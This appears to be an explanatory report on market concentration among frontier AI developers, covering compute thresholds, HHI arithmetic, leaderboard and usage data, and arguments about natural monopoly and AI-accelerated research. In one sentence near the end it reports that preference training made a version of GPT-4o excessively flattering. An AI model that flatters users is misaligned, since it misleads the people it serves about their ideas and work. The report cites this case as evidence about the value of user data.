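# Is the supply of frontier AI consolidating or fragmenting? New labs, national computing programmes and developers outside the United States

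## What counts as a frontier supplier and how concentration is measured

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given date. Most are large language models, which companies train on vast amounts of text and code. Companies sell them as chat assistants, as agents that carry out tasks on a computer, or as a service that programmers build into their own software. Training one takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of money, so few organisations try. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China.

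People disagree about whether this group is shrinking or growing. Some think the cost of chips and data centres is reducing the field to a handful of firms. Others think newer labs are opening it up, helped by open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A third view is that some parts of the industry are concentrating while others spread out. The disagreement is partly about facts, but a surprising amount comes from people counting different things.

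### The layers of supply

Several firms are involved in supplying AI to users. Nvidia designs the most widely used AI chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, including those of Nvidia's competitors. Amazon buys chips in bulk, installs them in data centres and rents out the computing capacity ("compute"). Anthropic rents that capacity to train and run its Claude models. People use AI models through applications, such as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

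The four layers that matter most here are chips, cloud, models and applications. *Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, adds training data as a fifth and finds a different obstacle to competition in each. New chip designers face long development times and customers whose software already runs on a competitor's hardware. Cloud companies need enormous capital, and their customers find it expensive to leave. Model developers must spend most of their money before they earn any. In applications, as with search engines and phones, a product can win because it is bundled with something else or is the default.

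Most frontier labs do not own the chips they use. *AI Chip Owners*, from the research institute Epoch AI, lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers of compute, and Amazon and Google as Anthropic's. Several of these suppliers also compete with the labs they serve. Google trains its own Gemini models, and Amazon and Microsoft have in-house labs, though Epoch AI judges these much less advanced than Google's. Among major developers without a larger parent company, only xAI owned most of its compute, and SpaceX has since bought xAI.

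The big cloud companies also depend on OpenAI and Anthropic, because they earn money by hosting the two labs' models for their own customers. Still, a firm active in several layers can favour its own products, and Google is active in all four. Renting also makes concentration harder to measure. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company, so a ranking of chip owners makes OpenAI and Anthropic look far smaller than they are.

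### How many frontier developers are there?

Lawmakers have mostly settled on training compute as their test. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP. The rationale, according to Epoch AI, is that training compute is a useful proxy for capability, because models trained with more of it tend to score better on benchmarks (standard tests of AI performance).

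The number of developers that pass this test depends heavily on where the threshold is set. Epoch AI's list of publicly disclosed models over 10²⁵ FLOP, which runs to mid-2025, has 33 models from twelve developers, including the chip maker Nvidia, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Only two of the twelve, xAI with Grok-3 and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4, have a model estimated above 10²⁶. Two is almost certainly too low, because Epoch AI gives no figure for several OpenAI and Google models. It also labels its Claude estimate speculative. Leading labs have stopped publishing the details needed to calculate compute, so outsiders often estimate it from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute is known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

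California's AI safety law uses the higher threshold. According to JD Supra's *California SB 53*, a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP is a "frontier developer", and a "large" one if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The think tank Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, but also writes that no current model comes within several orders of magnitude of the threshold. These claims are hard to reconcile, and the second conflicts with Epoch AI's figure of 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok-3, which is one of its firmer estimates.

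A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. Such an increase is poor evidence that rivals are catching up, since a lab can cross a threshold from 2023 while falling further behind the leaders of 2026. One remedy is a threshold that rises with the technology. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* calls a model "frontier" if it was in the top ten by training compute on release. But this definition is no use for counting frontier developers, because there can never be more than ten of them at a time.

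Closeness to the best model is a more direct test. Arena, a public website, shows people answers from two AI models, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into scores like those of chess players. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's best model scored 1,503, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481, which puts four developers within 25 points. Under the usual chess formula, a model with a 25-point lead would win only about 54 votes in 100. A 50-point band adds at least two Chinese developers, ByteDance (1,464) and Z.ai (1,454). Developers can tune a model to please Arena's voters, so a high score may partly reflect that tuning.

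The frontier can also be defined by what buyers get for their money. The OECD plots the quality of models against their price and calls the upper edge of the plot the "AI economic frontier". A developer is on it if nobody else offers equal quality for less. A small, cheap model can qualify even if it is far from the most capable, so more firms count under this definition. OECD researchers counted eight in April 2026, out of 47 developers making language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding.

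In the spring of 2026, there were four frontier developers when measured by closeness to the best model and eight when measured by price for quality. The first count is more relevant to somebody worried about dangerous new abilities. A company that wants routine paperwork done cheaply has at least eight suppliers to choose from.

### Measuring concentration

Once the market is defined, the simplest measure of concentration is the number of firms in it. But a firm with half the sales then counts the same as one with a thousandth of them. The concentration ratio accounts for size by adding up the market shares of the largest two or four firms. When the US Supreme Court blocked a merger of Philadelphia banks in 1963, it noted that the deal would lift the top two banks' combined share from 44% to 59%.

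American regulators now rely on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. To compute it, square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. If n firms have equal shares, each has 100/n per cent, and the total is n × (100/n)² = 10,000/n. Five equal firms therefore give 2,000 and six give 1,667. A market with an HHI of 2,500 is as concentrated as one with four equal firms, however many firms it actually has. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index is higher when there are fewer firms and when their shares are less equal. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Merger Law*, singles out this property as the index's particular value. If two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

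Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, which are still current, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". Under the US Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves it above 1,800 or creates a firm with more than 30% of the market. The merging companies can try to rebut that presumption. Older articles often give higher thresholds of 2,500 and 200, which come from the 2010 guidelines (Congressional Research Service, 2024). The 2023 version went back to the figures used from 1982 until 2010. After the change of administration, Andrew Ferguson, as chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, told staff in February 2025 that the commission would keep the 2023 guidelines until the agencies adopted a revision. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026*, a legal guide updated in July 2026,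 describes them as still shaping merger review. The thresholds are for judging mergers, so an HHI above 1,800 doesn't in itself mean that anyone has broken the law.

An invented example shows how the measures can move in different directions. Three AI firms, A, B and C, sell 40, 40 and 20 units a year. Five years later the market is five times as large. A sells 275 units, B sells 175, C sells 25, and five newcomers sell 5 each. There are now eight firms, and all three original firms sell more than they did. Yet A's share has risen from 40% to 55%, and the HHI has risen too. This can happen easily in a growing market, because newcomers can find customers even while the leader takes most of the new business. Suppose instead that A reaches the same 55% but nine other firms split the rest equally. The HHI is then lower than it was at the start, even though A's share has risen.

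| Invented market | Firms | Leader's share | Top two | HHI | Same HHI as this many equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 | 40% | 80% | 3,600 | 2.8 |
| Later, A and B pull ahead | 8 | 55% | 90% | 4,280 | 2.3 |
| Later, only A pulls ahead | 10 | 55% | 60% | 3,250 | 3.1 |

Someone who says the market fragmented and someone who says it consolidated could both be reading from the second row.

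Measuring concentration in AI also requires choosing what to measure shares of. Revenue, users and computing power give different rankings, and the OECD notes that data on market shares are hard to get. Computing power at least has a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which restates any stock of chips as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak performance. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak performance of an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Where shares are too uncertain to square and add, the US guidelines let the authorities count significant competitors instead, which is roughly what the Arena test does.

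These measures describe a market at one moment, so they don't capture contestability, which is how easily a new or trailing firm can take customers from the leaders. Four firms that overtake one another every quarter may serve customers better than ten firms whose customers can't switch. The OECD treats contestability as the critical issue and lists its conditions as low switching costs, limited gatekeeping and the absence of exclusionary conduct. There is no formula for contestability, so analysts look for signs such as how long a model stays on the economic frontier, which is only a few months in the OECD's data.

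Capability lag is how long after the leaders a rival reaches the same level of measured performance. Epoch AI measures it on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. If the leaders speed up, a rival that stays four months behind will trail by more points, so the gap in capability can widen even when the lag is steady.

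### Why AI safety researchers care

People concerned with AI safety have reasons to fear both consolidation and fragmentation. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the European Commission requires providers of the most advanced models to address risks that include chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI itself. Each additional frontier developer is one more company that has to manage these risks, and one more party that would have to consent to any agreement to slow down. More developers can also spread dangerous abilities further, especially if some publish their weights, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. On tests of hacking ability, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* put open-weight models only six to seven months behind closed ones in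 October 2026. A field of two or three developers would be easier to supervise, but it would give a few executives great power over a technology that other firms and governments depend on. The OECD warns that dominant firms could use undue influence to shape the rules that bind them. Such a field would also be fragile. TSMC makes nearly all leading chips, so a war or an earthquake in Taiwan could cut off supply to almost every developer at once.

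### The starting point, 2022 to early 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the much stronger GPT-4 the following March, and for about a year it was largely alone at the frontier. In early 2023 its best model scored 1,322 on Arena, while Google's scored 1,117. At that gap, voters would prefer OpenAI's answer about three times in four. The best open-weight model in May 2023, Vicuna-13B, trailed GPT-4 by 174 points. Stanford HAI describes the American lead over China that year as substantial. The OECD's economic frontier included only two developers at the time.

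The upper layers of the AI supply chain, chips and cloud computing, already had few major suppliers. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the type of chip that most AI runs on, and that three companies had 74% of the cloud market.

Measured by training compute, the group of frontier model developers began to grow in late 2023. OpenAI was the only developer on Epoch AI's list above 10²⁵ FLOP until November 2023, when the Californian start-up Inflection AI announced Inflection-2. Google, Anthropic, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu (now Z.ai) had all followed by March 2024. Arena's voters, however, still ranked a version of GPT-4 first in January 2024.

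## The case that supply is consolidating

In September 2023, when GPT-4 still had no close rival, Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, found a "strong tendency towards market concentration" in foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. By the time they revised the paper, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4 on Arena. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described the competition as fierce but kept the warning. They point out that digital platforms also went through years of rapid entry and heavy losses before a shake-out left one or a few firms earning monopoly profits. If AI is following the same course, the number of labs competing today is weak evidence of how many will be competing in ten years.

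Four mechanisms could bring about such a shake-out in AI, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Large training bills and cheap use

Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of a foundation model into three parts. Training it is a large fixed cost, which the developer pays whether it has a hundred customers or a hundred million. Adapting it to each field, such as healthcare, adds a smaller fixed cost. Each use by a customer costs little.

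Suppose two developers each spend $2 billion training equally good models and must recover that cost within a year. Each job a model does for a customer costs another $1 to run, so the average cost per job is $1 plus a share of the training cost. That average is $1.20 for a developer that sells 10 billion jobs in the year and $3.00 for one that sells 1 billion. At a market price of $1.50 per job, the larger developer makes $3 billion and the smaller one loses $1.5 billion.

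| Invented case | Training bill | Jobs, large seller | Jobs, small seller | Average cost, large seller | Average cost, small seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $2 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion | $1.20 | $3.00 |
| Training bill triples | $6 billion | 10 billion | 1 billion | $1.60 | $7.00 |
| Training bill and sales both triple | $6 billion | 30 billion | 3 billion | $1.20 | $3.00 |

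The same arithmetic limits how many developers a market can support. If n firms share the market equally, each earns mQ/n, where Q is the number of jobs in the whole market and m is the margin on each job after running costs. This covers the training bill, F, only if n is no greater than mQ/F. With the starting figures, mQ/F is 0.50 × 11 ÷ 2 = 2.75, so the market can support two firms. A price war reduces m and therefore the number of firms that can survive. Korinek and Vipra cite observers who thought that the leading labs' prices in 2024 barely covered their running costs.

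Breadth also helps large developers, because the same model can correct a manuscript, plan a holiday, check code and give health advice. A company that trains a model only for health advice has to recover the full cost of training from health customers, while a general developer only has to pay to adapt the model it already has.

Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two could. In the example, two developers spend $4 billion on training where one would have spent $2 billion. Korinek and Vipra write that rising training costs create "a growing force towards natural monopoly". They add that the market is also growing, and that nobody knows whether it or training costs will grow faster. This matters because, as the table shows, the small seller's disadvantage stays the same if sales keep pace with training costs.

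If the argument is right, training costs should grow faster than what developers earn after running costs, and smaller developers should drop out. Korinek and Vipra saw an early sign of this when Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI in March 2024. Four months earlier, Inflection had announced one of the first models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The best objection is that training bills are small compared with the market. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) puts the cost of training GPT-5 at perhaps $1 billion and the yearly cost of running ChatGPT at around $5 billion, against expected revenue of more than $13 billion for OpenAI in 2025. Those figures leave room for several firms, but probably not for many small ones. If running costs rise in proportion to use, a rival with the same training bill and half of ChatGPT's users would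 pay about 17% more per user, and one with a tenth of the users would pay two and a half times as much.

The fixed cost is also probably higher than $1 billion. Estimates of training costs usually cover only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Much of the labs' spending on research and growth is also a fixed cost, because a lab that stopped doing research would soon have an outdated model. Goldstein and Salib attribute the labs' losses largely to this spending, but treat it as separate from the cost of competing. The computer scientist Andy Konwinski puts the total cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars (in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*).

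Goldstein and Salib have a stronger point about timing, since Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves about every eight months. If the small seller in the example waits 16 months, its training bill falls from $2 billion to $500 million and its average cost from $3.00 to $1.50. By then the leader has a better model to sell, so waiting works only if enough customers will accept a model of last year's quality.

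### Revenue, user data and the next model

A lead in sales can also become a lead in quality. Revenue pays for chips, and more chips allow larger training runs, which tend to produce better models that bring in more revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic have both expanded their computing capacity rapidly as their sales have grown. Korinek and Vipra add that researchers like to work with plenty of compute and other good researchers, so a new lab has to pay extra to hire them.

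Customers can also strengthen a leading developer's advantage. Their conversations with a model provide training data for the next one. They also get used to a product, and INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, identifies the money and effort of switching as a source of lock-in.

User data does not appear to be decisive, because OpenAI had the most customers and did not pull away from its rivals. At the end of 2023, ChatGPT and Microsoft's products built on OpenAI's models took 69% of spending on generative AI, while Google took 7%. By March 2026, Google, Anthropic and xAI all had models that Arena's voters ranked above OpenAI's best.

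Diminishing returns to data and changes in training methods help explain why the data advantage was so weak. Korinek and Vipra cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that data can favour the firm that is behind, if each extra batch is worth much less than the one before. The leader learns very little from its billionth conversation, while a smaller rival is still learning from its millionth. Goldstein and Salib describe how labs now improve models through reinforcement learning. Engineers give a model hard problems with answers that a computer can check, as in mathematics. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This takes well-designed problems and a lot of compute, but hardly any customer data. They concede that user data could matter again for work that no computer can check, such as an electrician's.

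The loop from revenue to compute is harder to dismiss, because reinforcement learning needs compute too. But money from elsewhere can break the loop. xAI had a model in Arena's top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that the market was open to "someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". Google, which can draw on its advertising income, is a more recent example. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's new model matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a broad index of capability in September 2026, with 53 points. Google's next-best model had 41.

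Both examples count against the idea of a single runaway leader, but they fit well with a field of a few very rich firms. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* makes a similar argument about the big cloud companies, which are rich enough to survive losses that would put a smaller competitor out of business. This version of the argument holds only if the few developers with the most compute pull further ahead of everyone else, though they may keep overtaking one another.

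### AI that speeds up AI research

Korinek and Vipra also describe a feedback loop that digital platforms never had. AI models do a growing share of the programming that goes into new AI models. A lab with a better model can therefore finish the next one sooner, use it to build its successor, and "separate itself further and further from the competition". They add that this works only if progress does not become harder too quickly. At the extreme, a model would improve itself without human help, which the mathematician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

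Faster research can widen a leading lab's advantage in capability even if its rivals stay the same number of months behind. Suppose lab B follows the same path as lab A, four months later. Both gain 2 points a month on a capability index, so A leads by 8 points. A then builds a model that doubles its pace of research. Over the next four months A gains 16 points and B gains 8, so the lead grows to 16. B then builds an equivalent model and doubles its own pace, and the lead stops growing. B is still four months behind, but the gap in capability has doubled. If research kept accelerating, the same four-month lag could eventually be the difference between a system that replaces experts and one that only assists them. For the lag to lengthen, A would need something that B couldn't copy, such as more chips.

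So AI would have to speed up research as a whole, and the leader would have to gain more from the speedup than its rivals.

The evidence conflicts on the first point. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI was automating some components of the work. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, an article in Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI can write most of the code without making research much faster. If coding takes 30% of a project's time and AI cuts that to nothing, the project goes only about 1.4 times as fast.

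In October, Google DeepMind credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually high score to more compute and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the lab, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International reported. The reasons for the lab's gains may have changed by late November, but the October assessment is more detailed and deserves more weight for the period it covers.

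The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, thinks research is already accelerating. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) relies mainly on an estimate that AI is speeding up the work of one lab. All its authors now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. The estimate can support a forecast about the pace of progress, but it can't show that this lab is leaving the others behind, because they may be speeding up too.

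As of October 2026, no developer had a clear lead. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that Gemini 4 Argon was the closest Google had come to the frontier since February. Such scores cover only models that outsiders can test, so they would not show a lead that a lab had kept private.

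The main objection to this mechanism is that labs sell the tools that are supposed to keep them ahead, so a rival can pay for the leader's best model and use it in its own research. Leaders have some reason to prevent this. Konwinski recounts that in 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently worsen a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system with it. The company reversed the policy after researchers protested. The objection would be much weaker if leading labs began to keep their best models for internal use for long periods.

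### What a bust would do

Supply could also consolidate if funding runs short. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission who now writes for Brookings, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (2026) that a bust like those in the railroad industry could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. He had already argued that AI was consolidating around firms that control data, computing power and distribution, according to the trade publication PYMNTS.

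In 1873, the failure of Jay Cooke's bank set off a five-year depression and bankrupted more than a hundred railroads. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) compares the railroad boom with today's AI boom and cites a Brookings projection that spending on AI infrastructure will be an even larger share of the economy. Kshirsagar writes in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American railroad mileage by the early 1900s. The financier J. P. Morgan's syndicate, for example, reorganised bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway. Kshirsagar finds the same pattern in electricity after 1932 and in telecoms after the dot-com crash, when Level 3 Communications bought the assets of several bankrupt competitors.

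A bust cuts a developer's income and its access to new funding, but its debts and training bills remain. Firms with cash can then buy the struggling ones cheaply. But three industries are a small sample, and about thirty years passed between the railroad crash and the emergence of the seven groups, so that consolidation may have had other causes.

In the autumn of 2026, investors had reason to worry about a bust. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Reuters attributed the November fall partly to doubts about financing and the returns on AI spending. Falling share prices would not be enough to confirm Wheeler's view unless weaker AI companies also failed or were forced to sell, and the dominant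 firms bought them.

One reply is that a bust could ruin the leaders too. A large developer that has borrowed heavily, or promised to buy years of computing capacity, may be in more danger than a small one with few obligations. The survivors would then be companies with other sources of income, and Kshirsagar names Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta. Governments might also bail out failing companies. Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* urges policymakers to prepare now to refuse such requests from big technology companies. A bailout would keep the leaders in place, and so would a takeover by one of those four companies, although OpenAI or Anthropic might lose its independence.

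A more hopeful reply is that bankrupt data centres would sell their chips cheaply, which would help new labs enter. The telecom crash left behind fibre-optic cable that internet companies used for decades. Kshirsagar doubts that AI chips will do the same, because heavy use and rapid improvement give them a useful life of only one to three years. This is a serious problem for a newcomer that wants to train the best model, but less so for one that wants to run a good model at a low price, since older chips can still do that.

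Trained models don't wear out. If the developer of an open-weight model went bankrupt, anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep using and improving them. Kshirsagar suggests that open-weight models could be the useful thing an AI bust leaves behind.

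## The case that supply is fragmenting

The number of suppliers has risen so far, and the case for consolidation is mostly a forecast. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. Over the same period, the number of active text models rose from 22 to 453, and a quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80%. The number of developers on the economic frontier rose from two to eight in three years.

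The case that supply is fragmenting requires enough rivals to offer models nearly as good as a leader's, at prices that would lead customers to switch if the leader charged too much or stopped improving. Not every newcomer has to match OpenAI. The frontier count is better evidence for this case than the total number of developers, because it takes account of both quality and price.

### How a model falls off the economic frontier

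Developers charge business customers per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They set one price for the text a customer sends and another, usually higher, for the text the model writes. According to the OECD's *AIKoD data*, a note on methods, the organisation combines the two by assuming that three-quarters of the tokens are input:

price = 0.75 × input price + 0.25 × output price

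It adjusts the second term for reasoning models, because customers pay for intermediate steps they never see. It combines scores from several benchmarks into an index of quality. A model is on the frontier in a given month if no other model of at least the same quality costs less.

In this invented example, three models are on sale in May and a fourth, D, arrives in June.

| Invented model | Quality | Input price | Output price | Combined price | On the frontier in May | On the frontier in June |
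|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 | Yes | No |
| B | 45 | $0.40 | $1.60 | $0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 40 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.50 | No | No |
| D | 62 | $1.00 | $5.00 | $2.00 | Not yet released | Yes |

Model A's quality and price don't change between May and June, but it drops off the price-performance frontier because D is better and costs half as much. B is much weaker than D but stays on the frontier because D costs nearly three times as much.

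The best model is on the frontier whatever its price. In February 2025 that was OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek's R1 was close behind and more than 25 times cheaper, according to a Herald Business column by one of the OECD measure's creators.

*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) found that cheaper and better models replaced about 30% of those on the frontier every month. At that rate, a model stays there for a little over three months on average. In mid-2025, five or six developers alternated at the frontier, and around ten more were close behind.

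A model can also lose its place at the frontier to its developer's next model. If A and D come from the same company, the change adds no new supplier.

The figure of 453 models needs even more careful interpretation. The OECD's database counts each new combination of six technical traits as a separate model, including size, update date and the amount of text the model can read at once. One developer can therefore add a dozen entries with a single family of models. Developers had an average of about 2.4 models each in January 2024 and 9.6 in April 2026. If the average had stayed at 2.4, the 47 developers would have had about 115 models.

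### Do customers switch?

A developer can be on the frontier without having many customers. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) examines what customers use. It draws on daily usage figures for 2025 from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can reach hundreds of models through one connection, and on company-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service for July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Microsoft and a third has a post at Amazon.

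The usage leader on OpenRouter changed repeatedly. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google overtook it and had just over 40% by mid-year, and xAI gained a large share after releasing a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, in late August. The ten most-used models in December accounted for about 60% of all usage, and none had been available in February.

A leader on OpenRouter can lose its position within months. But Anthropic, Google and xAI were three of the four developers closest to the top of Arena in March 2026, so the lead moved among a small group, although DeepSeek reached 20% of usage at its peak. Concentration stayed fairly stable during the year. The largest developer at any given time had 25% to 50% of usage, and the second largest had 15% to 30%.

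Different models lead in different kinds of work, which makes it harder for one company to take the whole market. Within each kind of work, though, usage is more concentrated than on OpenRouter as a whole. Demirer and colleagues calculate an HHI of between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing, and close to 8,000 for translation. If translation had only two suppliers, an HHI of 8,000 would mean one had about 89% of usage.

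To find out where a new model's users come from, the researchers compared daily usage in the 20 days before and after major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, while usage of rival models such as GPT-4o hardly changed. Anthropic's customers were upgrading rather than changing suppliers. Grok Code Fast 1 took the lead in programming from Anthropic, but usage of other models did not drop immediately, so it seems to have grown mostly by attracting new usage.

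Azure's records show more loyalty among customers than OpenRouter's do. The share of companies using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025, but most of those companies still did more than 90% of their work with a single model. The researchers interpret this as experimentation with the others. OpenAI also made the only widely used models on Azure at the time, so a company using two models often had one supplier. OpenRouter's customers are mainly young firms that build apps, and the marketplace exists to make switching easy, so its figures probably overstate how readily a typical large company would switch.

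In the OpenRouter data, the number of organisations with a model on the marketplace rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and most of the newcomers offer open-weight models. The number with closed models has stayed at ten since April 2025. These are running totals, so they can't fall when a developer gives up, and they include some organisations that only modified somebody else's model. Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed ones of similar measured quality, but their share of usage declined after August 2025.

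### The industry's own study

More recent figures suggest that the leading American developers have lost ground. *Generative AI* (CCIA, 2026), which the consultancy RBB Economics prepared for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, reports that the three largest US model developers' share of usage on one major gateway for developers fell from 72% in June 2025 to 29% a year later. First place on a popular coding leaderboard changed hands 13 times in 22 months. In 2025, 28 firms released more than 90 models, and 78% of companies now use two or more model families. Jones (2026) summarises the report's findings in *New CCIA Study Finds Generative AI Market Remains Dynamic and Competitive*.

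CCIA represents large technology companies, and the report's recommendation of vigilance rather than "broad, pre-emptive regulatory intervention" suits their interests. *Why current GenAI market dynamics suggest competition is working* (Curry, Haraj Touzani and colleagues, 2025), written for RBB and also supported by CCIA, had already reached a favourable verdict. The funding is a reason to check what the figures measure, though it doesn't make them wrong. Two companies could swap first place 13 times without a third ever reaching it. The 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how much each company uses its second model, and companies on Azure usually used theirs very little.

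In the study, the three leaders' share of tokens fell from 72% to 29%. Even if the same is true of other marketplaces, a share of usage can be very different from a share of revenue. If the three leaders charged ten times as much per token as everyone else, they would still collect about 80% of the revenue with 29% of the tokens.

### Why AI may not be a natural monopoly

Usage figures cover the past year or two. Goldstein and Salib, whose Minnesota Law Review essay is the source of several of the objections to the consolidation case, argue that the industry's structure will keep it competitive.

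Their central claim is that following is far cheaper than leading. A model's capability improves as a power law of the compute used to train it, so each further gain takes much more compute than the last. In the simplest version, the error in predicting text is proportional to C⁻ᵃ, where C is training compute and a is a small number. If a = 0.05, ten times the compute reduces the error by about 11%, and halving the error takes about a million times the compute. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute would have an error only 12% higher. Falling training costs also help followers.

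Goldstein and Salib's main example is DeepSeek's V3. OpenAI has said that GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training V3, a far better model, for just over $5 million. Critics replied that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI had research costs too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million.

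If they are right, a leader can charge monopoly prices only for work that the followers' models can't do, and only until the followers catch up. In the OpenRouter data, most customers seem content with less than the best model. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7 on a common index of capability, but about 90% of usage went to models that scored 0.6 or less. Programming is a partial exception, because programmers tend to choose models near the frontier. The leaders' temporary monopoly may therefore cover some of the most valuable work.

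Other developers' ability to follow the leaders also depends on access to the leaders' models. Developers often make cheap models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A leader would make this harder by keeping its best model private.

Goldstein and Salib next claim that AI lacks the network effects that made social media so concentrated. Each person who joins Facebook gives the others someone new to connect with, whereas ChatGPT's users gain little from one another. User data could have had a similar effect, but reinforcement learning has made that data less important. Too much of it can even do harm. OpenAI found in 2025 that training on users' preferences had made a version of GPT-4o excessively flattering. A newcomer can therefore do without hundreds of millions of users, but it still needs chips, and engineers who can design good training problems. Those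 engineers are scarce enough that Meta was rumoured to be offering some of them $100 million.

The essay's third argument is about whether concentration is harmful. Goldstein and Salib accept that roughly four firms dominate the leading edge. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for work on how competition and profit drive innovation. A firm has little reason to improve its product if it has no rivals, and it can't earn back its development costs if rivals copy everything at once. Four leaders with followers a few months behind might be close to ideal, because each leader profits from an advance for a short time and then has to make another.

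This could be true without supply fragmenting. In Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045, four leading AI companies each bring in $10 trillion a year, but competition holds their profit margins to about 1%. Customers would get low prices, but the four companies would still run about 6% of the world economy. That might satisfy a competition regulator, but it would do little to reassure someone worried about how much power AI companies have.

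Goldstein and Salib also point to the industry's history. In 2017 Google had the money and the computers, and it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI and Anthropic later overtook it. Both took large investments from big technology companies, though Goldstein and Salib note that none of those investors controls them outright. The example shows that a rich incumbent can lose its lead. It is weaker evidence that a start-up could overtake one now, when the incumbents know what the technology is worth.

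### The size of the newcomers

The growth from 9 developers to 47 would be stronger evidence of fragmentation if the newcomers were large. Nine equal firms have an HHI of 1,111. If four of 47 firms have 20% of the market each and the other 43 split the rest equally, the HHI is about 1,609, which means the market is more concentrated. Without market shares, the OECD's count doesn't show whether all 47 developers are real competitors or a few hold most of the market.

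Most of the 47 are also well behind, and only eight were on the economic frontier in April 2026. Nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China, so a buyer who wants to avoid both countries has gained much less choice than you would expect from the totals.

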